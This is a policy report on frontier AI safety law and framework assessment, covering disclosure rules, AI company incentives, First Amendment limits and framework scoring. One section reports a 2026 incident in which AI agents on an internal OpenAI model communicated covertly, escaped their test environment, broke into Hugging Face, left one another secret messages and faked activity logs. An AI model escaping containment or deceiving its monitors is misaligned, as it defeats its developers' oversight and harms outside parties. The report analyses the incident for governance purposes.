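Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds a yearly independent third-party audit, which no other US state requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to have a framework and an audit start on 1 January 2028. Auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of industry pressure.

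### Who should see what

Disclosure laws have to determine which information goes to the public, which goes only to the government, and which stays inside the company. Companies should publish information that outsiders need to judge them and that would give little help to attackers or competitors. They should give information only to the government if publishing it would do real damage but officials need it to protect people. Some information should stay inside the company because the danger of even officials having a copy would outweigh its usefulness to them.

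| Information | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who can approve a release, and under what rule | Public | Outsiders can't judge a decision without knowing who made it and how. An attacker learns nothing useful. |
| Summary of dangerous-capability tests on a released model | Public | Customers and researchers can compare models and challenge weak tests. |
| Abilities of a powerful model used only inside the company | Government only | Officials get early warning. Publication would tell spies which model to steal. |
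| An unrepaired flaw that let a model out of its test environment | Government only, then public after the repair | Officials can warn other companies that use the same software. |
| Weapon instructions that a model produced in a test | Nobody outside the company's test team | A summary of how much the answer would help a novice is enough for almost every purpose. |

California's law roughly follows this division. Companies publish their frameworks and their release reports. They send their internal-risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must restrict the internal-risk summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. It can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

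Confidential reporting has its own drawbacks. If officials ignore a warning, nobody outside can tell. The yearly public report may not help much. So few companies train models this large that even an anonymous description could identify one, so the office might have to remove most of the useful detail. A report filed in one state may also never reach officials in another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share its confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

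California also lets companies redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company could write "We removed two sentences that name the laboratory steps on which the model gave the most help", which would be far more informative than just "confidential business information".

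Companies can overuse trade secrecy more easily than the other grounds for redaction. A new training method can be a valuable secret, but it is much harder to see how a competitor would benefit from knowing the risk officer's name or how often a committee met. No official in California routinely checks redactions, so a company that overuses this ground may never have to defend its redactions. A government could ask companies to give the regulator the unredacted text and have officials check a few passages each year. That would make overuse risky without making any secrets public, although the regulator would need good enough security to protect the documents.

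### The incentive to write vaguely

Requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to write those frameworks vaguely, and California's law does little to prevent this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that promises to test its best model every three months would break the law by going five months without a test, but a company that promises to test "regularly" probably wouldn't.

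Illinois's audits may make this worse. An auditor who checks a company's conduct against its own framework will find more breaches if the framework is precise than if it is vague, so a company might remove numbers from its framework before its first audit. California's rule on changes wouldn't prevent that, because a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

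Anthropic may be an example. It had published a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In December 2025, before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under the law. It said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, which might go beyond the law or differ from it.

If the compliance framework is the only text that Anthropic must legally obey, the company could break a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy without risking a fine. Anthropic may have kept the two documents separate to limit its legal exposure. It may also have wanted to keep an ambitious voluntary policy and worried that lawyers would water it down if every sentence could lead to a lawsuit. A single document that follows the statute's ten topics is also easier for officials to check.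 The existence of two documents doesn't show which motive was stronger, or whether either mattered much.

It isn't clear that separating the compliance framework from the voluntary policy works. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition too, so an Attorney General could argue that it is also binding. The ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, so Anthropic couldn't safely claim to follow the voluntary policy while ignoring it. Comparing successive versions of both documents would give better evidence about the incentive. If numbers and deadlines gradually disappeared from the compliance framework but stayed in the voluntary policy, the change would be hard to explain as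 tidying up.

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to specify the form of the answer and leave the content to the company. For example, a company could decide how often to test and who approves releases, but it would have to state the number of months between tests and name the post responsible for approval. The same change would improve the G7 questionnaire.

Penalties can also encourage companies to make precise promises. California already ties the size of a fine to the severity of the violation, so the Attorney General could seek a small fine when a company reports its own missed deadline and a large one when it conceals one. Making precise promises would then be less risky than companies fear. The ban on misleading statements also provides some pressure to be precise, but it does little to deter vague claims such as "we test regularly", which are rarely false.

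### Free speech

American companies can also challenge a disclosure law in court, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are fairly lenient towards laws that require companies to disclose plain commercial facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. The Court accepted the requirement because the information was factual and uncontroversial and the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception.

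Courts are much more suspicious when a state makes a company give its views on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court covering California sided with X against a state law requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services. Companies had to give the state those assessments only if it asked, so courts may block a disclosure law even if the documents it requires stay confidential.

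A frontier developer could argue that its case is similar. Experts disagree when they predict whether a model might contribute to 50 deaths, and a company might not want to endorse the idea that its product is that dangerous. California could reply that it asks how a company tests a product and what the tests found, takes no side on what users may say, and lets the company choose its own thresholds. The law firm Akerman loosely compares Illinois's law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Securities law has required companies to describe their business risks for decades, so a ruling that no company may be made to discuss risk would disrupt those requirements as well as AI policy.

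The outcome may well depend on how a legislature words its questions. Asking when a company last ran a test, who ran it, and what the score was is close to requiring the plain facts that courts tend to allow, while asking how dangerous the company believes its model is to society looks much more like compelling an opinion. Answers to factual questions can also be checked. A legislature can further protect a law by making its parts separable, as California did, so that a court can strike down one requirement and leave the rest in force.

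### The 2026 OpenAI incident

California's law got its first serious test within seven months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, and it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model. Narayan explains that OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

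The state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definitions of a reportable incident clearly don't fit. No one was injured as a result of stolen model weights, the agents didn't kill or injure anyone, and there was no sign of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

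The definition about deception comes much closer to applying. Agents that fake their logs are arguably deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than to elicit deception. The behaviour must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Officials could reasonably disagree about whether it did, and a company deciding whether to report itself has a strong incentive to read the phrase narrowly.

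Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Wiener wrote both bills and has an interest in defending the vetoed one, and his claim can't be tested. But the legislature's analysis partly supports his criticism, because late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. Such a limit excludes a model that escapes without hurting anyone.

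The law requires more than incident reports. OpenAI's framework must describe how the company manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use, and the company must send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. If OpenAI broke its own framework, the Attorney General could seek a fine whether or not the event counted as a critical incident. But the framework would need to contain a promise about test environments specific enough to break, so vague drafting could prevent a fine. Mission Local reports that state lawmakers say it is "unclear" whether companies are following the law at all.

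In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Much of what outsiders know about the hack comes from OpenAI's own account and METR's independent one. Governments would be unwise to count on the next company being as forthcoming.

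Europe has a similar problem. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but that duty also depends on a single definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

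A better trigger would be based on the event, regardless of how much harm followed. For example, a company could have to report whenever a model gains access to a computer system outside its test environment without permission. Staff can establish that within hours, without judging whether it reveals a catastrophic risk. However, companies would file many more reports, many of them trivial, and an office that receives hundreds could miss the serious one. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat sorting the reports as one of the first problems to solve. Michael Chen, one of their co-authors, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will be responsible for sorting the reports.

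To keep the burden manageable, a rule could require a company to file a one-page notice within 72 hours of a model escaping a test environment, and a full report only if the model reached someone else's system, hid its actions from staff or caused harm. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to send California a full report on the Hugging Face hack even though nobody was hurt.

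## Scoring the published frameworks

Published frameworks are hard to compare. The twelve that SaferAI scored in December 2025 run to more than 100 pages, and each company uses its own headings and vocabulary, so a minister or a business customer can't easily tell which company has promised the most. In a framework assessment, someone outside the companies scores every framework against the same criteria.

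### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI, the French non-profit whose governance scores appeared earlier, explains its method in unusual detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four dimensions:

- **risk identification**, which covers the dangers a company looks for, including ones that nobody has listed yet;
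- **risk analysis and evaluation**, which covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures whether it is near the limit;
- **risk treatment**, which covers safeguards and the evidence that they work;
- **risk governance**, which covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

Each dimension counts for 25% of the total, and each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, for example, a company should state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. The scorer then gives a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 25% for sparse details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps.

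Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". Companies are meant to use a framework to decide in advance what they will do if they have a dangerous model, and a company that says it "may" pause development has left that decision open.

The criteria within a dimension don't all count equally, as a July 2025 score sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows. Anthropic got 50% for covering known risks and 10% for explaining why it had left others out. These two criteria have equal weight, so their average is 30%. That average makes up 40% of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so each criterion is worth 5% of the overall score. Having the right experts to search internally for unknown risks is worth only about 1%.

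One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. For each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies), SaferAI published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Publishing the reasons lets readers disagree with particular scores. Cohere, for example, leaves radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework, saying that research on these dangers is still immature. SaferAI gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions. A reader who finds Cohere's explanation reasonable can raise that score and recalculate the total.

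### The December 2025 results

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
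| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The overall peer ceiling is 54% in the full results but 51% in the paper's abstract, apparently because the abstract uses a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis instead of 39%.

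These scores are out of date. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute also notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The table is still useful for seeing how the scoring works, but not for judging a company today.

SaferAI chose a standard that no AI company was close to meeting, because it wanted to compare them with industries that have managed serious risks for decades. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it is a third of the way to being safe. Some of the gaps are still striking. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and none published estimates of how likely or how severe its threat scenarios were. Almost all scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

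Comparing scores from different years is risky because SaferAI has changed its rules. In October 2024 it counted everything a company had made public, including research papers and model cards (short reports on individual models). It later counted only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and partly because a paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. Semafor reported in July 2025 that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in the first round. Meta may well have improved, but the new rule probably also hurt DeepMind's score, because DeepMind publishes a lot of research.

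### Moving Google DeepMind from fifth to first

DeepMind scored 22, 21, 27 and 12 on the four dimensions, an average of 20.5. If it adopted its competitors' best governance provisions and changed nothing else, its governance score would rise from 12 to 75 and its average to (22 + 21 + 27 + 75) / 4 = 36.25. That would put it ahead of Anthropic, even though it had run no new tests and added no safeguards.

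This may mean that companies can improve a lot without spending much. A risk officer, an audit team and a committee require some salaries and some of senior managers' time, which is very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Other improvements are harder. If DeepMind matched the peer ceiling on risk analysis, it would gain only 4.5 points, and it would have to work out how to measure dangers that the whole industry struggles with. A government that wants quick progress should therefore probably start with governance.

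But DeepMind could arguably get most of those points by rewriting the document without changing its practices. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment, and can't tell how well the company carries it out. A company could score highly by promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor with little expertise or skip the audit altogether. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results.

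Scoring is still worthwhile despite this, because it counteracts the incentive that a law like California's gives companies to write vaguely. Under SaferAI's method, companies score better when their promises are precise. The law in turn makes it risky for a company to raise its score with promises it doesn't mean to keep, at least if somebody checks.

Rewarding firm promises can also penalise honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Anthropic had loosened its promise to pause development, and a scorer who prefers "will" to "may" would presumably mark it down. The lower score seems fair as long as readers understand what it measures, because outsiders can rely less on the new promise than on the old one, even if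 Anthropic behaves the same under both.

The DeepMind example also depends on weighting the four dimensions equally, and reasonable people could choose different weights. If governance counted for 10% and the other dimensions for 30% each, OpenAI would lead with about 33%, Anthropic would have 31%, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. DeepMind with its improved governance would reach only 28.5%. A government could avoid much of the argument over weights by publishing the four scores separately and setting a minimum for each, so that an excellent committee couldn't make up for missing safeguards.

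### A panel instead of a checklist

The Future of Life Institute relies much more on expert judgement. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks. The institute gathered public evidence and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai) answered the survey.

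Seven outside experts then graded the companies, although not every expert graded every domain. They included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each expert gave a company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades.

For safety frameworks, the institute borrowed SaferAI's four dimensions and some of its evidence, but left the grading to its own panel.

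| Company | SaferAI overall score, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Alibaba | Not scored | D- |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | F |

Across all six domains, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI averaged 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the index's summary table lists it with a C. The index's text lists it with a C+, and this inconsistency is a good reason not to rely much on a single letter grade.

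A panel is harder to game than a checklist. An expert who reads that OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group can also notice, as one reviewer did, that OpenAI's leadership can override the group, and can mark the company down. The institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw and some of their comments, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so a company can't trace its grade to particular sentences in its framework. A company that wants to know what to fix will get more help from SaferAI's 780 explanations.

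The two assessors disagree about Meta and DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues say they gave Meta credit for spelling out threat scenarios and for more detailed plans to monitor models after release, whereas DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Assessors who also count research and model cards tend to rate DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Timing also affects the comparison, because both companies updated their frameworks before the institute's panel graded them.

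SaferAI's own ranking of the two companies is also fragile. Meta led DeepMind by only 0.75 points before rounding. If a criterion is worth 5% of the total, as two were in the July 2025 score sheet, raising a company's mark on it from 25% to 50% adds 1.25 points. A scorer who read one paragraph more generously could therefore have put DeepMind ahead. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is nearly as fragile, but its 26-point lead over Cohere is not. A government would do better to put companies into a few broad bands than to rank them from first to last.

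### The Bletchley request

The British government tried something similar in 2023 but left the scoring to others. In September, the Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. The companies published them on 27 October, five days before the summit opened, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published its own guide, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which set out 42 good practices in nine areas.

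Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies against the 42 practices in a rapid review published by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people checked each score. A company got two points if it met a practice, one if it might have met it and none if it did not. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

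Most companies lost points because they had no published policy on what they would do as their models became more capable. Only Anthropic had one. OpenAI was still writing its policy, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. Anthropic lost points mainly on data, because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data rather than all its training data. Meta did badly on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, which is unsurprising because it was releasing its weights publicly.

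In the review, all six companies met one practice on the government's list, conducting research to advance AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this as a sign that the government had worded that practice too broadly. None of the six invited outsiders to examine its training data or was ready to withdraw a model quickly if people misused it.

Anthropic scored 82% in 2023 and 34% in 2025, but the two assessments used different standards, so the drop doesn't mean that its policies got worse. The British list in 2023 described practices that were already emerging in the AI industry, while SaferAI's criteria in 2025 came from much older industries. The British scoring was also more generous, since a company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would have got 50%. A government that wants to know whether companies are improving has to use the same standard each time.

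The request shows that a government can get companies to disclose a lot without passing a new law. Within about a month, several competing companies had published policies on the same nine subjects. They had a fixed deadline and a summit that the world's press would attend, and each knew that its rivals were answering the same questions. But the government published its detailed list on the same day as the answers, so the companies may not have seen the final version before they wrote their policies. A government that repeated the exercise should run it every year and publish its criteria a few months before the companies' deadline.

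### Companies that publish nothing

SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework. It lists six Seoul signatories that had promised to publish one but hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two signatories without a score, IBM and Samsung, aren't on that list.

This rule might reasonably lead a company with a weak framework to conclude that it should have published nothing. Cohere published its framework as promised and came last in the table, with a score of 8%. Mistral isn't in the table because it never published the framework it had also promised.

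The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by also grading companies without a framework. Four of the nine companies it graded had none, and all four got a D- or an F for that domain. The institute also grades companies on whether they answer its survey. In December 2025, five leading companies took part for the first time, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, didn't. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh overall, though the reviewers had many other complaints about it.

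Even under the institute's grading, a developer with a weak framework gains very little by publishing it. xAI's framework earned it a D, one step above the D- that Alibaba and Z.ai got without one. Reviewers had given those two companies some credit, perhaps fairly, for having dedicated safety teams.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed an argument that companies will disclose even if nobody makes them. Suppose that five companies have safety practices worth 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 points, and that customers know the scores but not which company has which. If no company publishes anything, customers treat them all as average, at 50. The companies with 70 and 90 points are better than that, so they publish. The three silent companies now average 30, so the one with 50 points has a reason to publish too. The last two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes as well. Customers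 can then work out that the only silent company is the worst one. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling can stop early if publishing is expensive. Suppose publishing costs a company the equivalent of 25 points, because it needs lawyers and could be fined for breaking a written promise. The companies with 90 and 70 points still publish. The company with 50 points would gain only 20 points by publishing, so it stays silent, as do the two weaker companies, and customers can't tell the three apart.

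The argument also assumes that customers know a silent company has something to disclose. A start-up that has never tested its model for dangerous abilities has no results to publish, and from outside it looks the same as a company that ran the tests and withheld bad results. Customers must also be able to trust what companies publish, which they can't do if the worst company can copy the best company's wording. And they must notice when a company has published nothing, but most people choosing a chatbot probably compare price and quality and never ask whether its developer has a safety framework.

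All of these problems seem to apply to frontier AI. The six companies that SaferAI names did not publish even though they had publicly promised to, which should have made their silence look especially bad. Silence also doesn't seem to have made Mistral unwelcome among governments, since it signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety a few months after coming last in the 2026 index.

A government can make it much easier to notice when a company hasn't published a framework. It could decide in advance which companies to cover, using rules like those discussed earlier, and give each one a row in the table. A company without a framework would get 0% and the words "no framework published". Adding the six signatories without frameworks to SaferAI's table in this way would lower the median from 18% to 13.5% and put six companies below Cohere.

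The score is meant to measure what outsiders can verify, so a company that publishes no framework gets a zero even if it manages risk well. This could be unfair, but the company can respond by publishing one. A stronger objection is that writing a full framework might be a waste of time for small developers and companies that no longer train frontier models. The government should leave these companies off the list, so that a zero always means a company had something to publish and didn't publish it.

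### Who should do the scoring

A government could score frameworks itself, rely on non-profits or accredit private firms to do it.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government office | Can demand unpublished text and ask follow-up questions | Takes no fees from companies, but ministers may want to protect a national champion | Answers to elected politicians, and can attach consequences to a score |
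| Non-profit | Sees public documents and whatever companies volunteer | Usually takes no fees, but has donors and often campaigns on AI policy | Has no public mandate, so its influence depends on its reasoning and reputation |
| Accredited private firm | Can see internal records if its contract allows | Often depends on fees from the companies it assesses | Depends on the government's standards and on its willingness to withdraw accreditation |

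Access matters less for scoring frameworks than for most kinds of oversight because the frameworks are public, so non-profits could start without anyone's permission. When SaferAI released its first ratings in 2024, its founder, Siméon Campos, presented them as a way to fill the gap until governments made their own assessments (Chow, 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*). Officials have an advantage when the public version omits information. For example, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

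Non-profits can have conflicts of interest even when companies don't pay them for a score. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, then ranked it third out of twelve overall and second on governance. SaferAI disclosed its role, and anyone can check its reasoning, but advisers tend to recommend what they believe in and then score it well. The Future of Life Institute's overall grade has a different problem, because one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can manage its risks carefully and still oppose that policy, so a government couldn't simply adopt the grade.

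Private assessors have the most obvious conflict of interest, because a firm that gives low scores may lose customers. Developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already pay for some outside testing of their models, and the institute's reviewers thought these payments limited the testing's independence. Anthropic and OpenAI are now expanding their work with outside evaluators, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes widespread questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. A government could reduce the conflict by collecting a fee from every covered company and choosing the assessor itself. This would be worthwhile for audits of internal records, but it seems excessive for reading a public document.

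Government scores carry the most weight, so they are also the most tempting to influence. A ministry that hopes to attract a company's next data centre, or that buys its models for the armed forces, may not want to give the company a score as low as 8%. Officials could also be embarrassed if they give a well-written framework a high score and the company later has a serious accident.

The best arrangement is probably for the government to choose the companies and the criteria, and to pay two outside teams to score the frameworks separately. Both teams would publish their reasons, and neither could include anyone who had recently advised a company being scored. Companies would have two weeks to correct factual errors before publication. Where the teams disagreed by more than one step on a criterion, the government would publish both marks, since a large disagreement often means the company's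 wording is unclear. This wouldn't cost much, because SaferAI needed only four people to score all twelve frameworks.

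## Giving companies a reason to take part

Companies can ignore a low score, or not sign up at all and carry on as before. To change this, a government has to make the benefits of joining outweigh the burdens. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1990s, when environmental agencies asked factories to pollute less without ordering them to.

### Why a company would join

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled polluters that join an agreement because legislators may otherwise pass a law. They developed the argument in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In a simplified version of the model, a company joins if:

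cost of the commitment − reward ≤ probability of a mandate × cost of the mandate

A mandate here is a law that would force a developer to do something similar or stricter. Suppose a mandate would cost a developer $100 million and the developer sees a 30% chance of one. Avoiding that threat is worth $30 million, so the developer refuses a commitment that costs $40 million. If the government adds a reward worth $15 million, the net cost falls to $25 million and the developer joins.

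Either a $10 million reward or a 40% chance of a mandate would have been just enough to secure the commitment. A government can therefore get the same commitment with a bigger reward or a more credible threat of a mandate. If it has neither, it will get only promises that require little of companies. This may be why so many companies accepted the Seoul clause on internal accountability, which is so vague that complying takes almost no effort.

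The example assumes that joining removes the threat completely, which no government can guarantee. The White House can oppose a federal law, but Illinois still passed its own. If joining only cuts the chance of a mandate from 30% to 10%, the developer's expected saving is $20 million, and the reward has to be at least $20 million.

Companies can also free-ride on one another. Suppose five developers each face a 30% chance of a mandate that would cost them $100 million. The government offers to drop the mandate if at least three of them accept a commitment costing $25 million each. Once three have joined, none of them wants to leave, because leaving would save $25 million but bring back an expected cost of $30 million. The other two are already safe and have no reason to join. Similarly, Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to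 meet a joint pollution target or face a tax, and found that some firms had a reason to take part even though others were free-riding.

It matters a lot which frontier AI developers take part, because those that stay out could be the most careless, whereas it may not matter much which factories cut pollution. The developers that stay out may also gain an advantage. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which companies that ignore safety move faster, spend less and take customers from more careful rivals. Each company that stays out therefore makes the commitment more expensive for those that join.

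Companies also don't want to go first. In the example, a developer that joined alone would pay $25 million and still face the mandate. Joint announcements, like those at the White House and in Seoul, help because every company commits on the same day. A government could discourage free riding by drafting a mandate that applies only to companies without a published framework, so that each company's risk of facing the mandate depends on its own choice.

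### Why it would keep the promise

Once a company has joined, it has to decide whether to do what it promised. If it cares only about money, it will do so when:

cost of complying ≤ chance of being caught × loss if caught

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation looks small by this test. If a duty costs $5 million and a company that skips it has a 50% chance of being caught, skipping it saves the company $5 million and costs it $500,000 on average. The loss from being caught would have to be $10 million to offset the savings. A single fine would be too small even if the company were certain to be caught.

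Besides paying the fine, a company caught breaking its framework may lose customers or staff, or be successfully sued. In the example, these additional losses would have to come to $9 million to make compliance worthwhile, which is less than 2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to face the fine. Many duties also cost far less than $5 million. Publishing a risk officer's name costs almost nothing, so a small fine is enough. The fine is weakest against duties that delay a product, because a month's delay could cost a large developer tens of millions of dollars.

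Companies also need to face consequences when they are caught breaking the rules. In July 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California's law by releasing its Grok 4.5 model without a transparency report, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. Anyone can notice a missing report, but the company loses very little if the Attorney General doesn't sue and customers don't care.

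Public attention also fades. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against a military project. Wildeford notes that Google dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. The world may have changed enough to justify that, but breaking the promise probably also did Google much less harm than it would have in 2018.

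### Six possible rewards

| Reward | Does it exist for frontier AI? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Public recognition | Yes | Ministers, in time and credibility |
| Government purchasing | Proposed | Taxpayers, if the best supplier doesn't qualify |
| Security intelligence and testing help | Yes, though not as a reward for good governance | Taxpayers |
| Safe harbour | Proposed, but California dropped it | People harmed by a model, who may get less compensation |
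| Lighter supervision | In the EU; proposed in the US | The public, if a relaxed regulator misses a danger |
| Better terms from investors and insurers | Companies disclose some risks to investors; insurance discounts are mostly an idea | Companies with worse practices |

Public recognition is the cheapest reward, and governments already use it heavily. Firms value it partly because it lets them show customers that they behave responsibly. In *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, Delmas and Terlaak identify this as one motive for joining environmental programmes. Summits also give companies a deadline, and Wildeford lists seven that published or updated a framework or a progress report around the Paris summit in February 2025. But governments usually praise companies on the day they sign, before anyone knows which will keep their promises, and give every signatory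 the same recognition. Independent ratings can later separate the good companies from the bad ones, if buyers read them.

A government could do more as a customer by buying only from developers that publish the six baseline items. Contracts can be worth much more than fines. Project Nimbus, an Israeli government contract in which Google takes part, is worth $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum fine for one violation. California has considered a very mild version of such a buying rule. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the January 2026 version of Senate Bill 813 would have set up a commission to advise state agencies that buy AI, using standards from outside verifiers, but the final law has no commission.

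Purchasing conditions fail when the buyer needs the product too badly to enforce them. An army that wants the most capable model may waive them for the company where they matter most. The conditions also have no effect on a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

Government help with security is attractive because companies can't buy it elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese state could steal the weights of leading American models, and that it could take years to become able to protect even some of them from such a strong attacker. Intelligence agencies know things about these attackers that no private consultant does. Governments can also offer some tests that companies can't buy elsewhere. The US agency responsible for the country's nuclear arsenal tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and government laboratories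 can use classified data to test for chemical and biological ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has also made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*).

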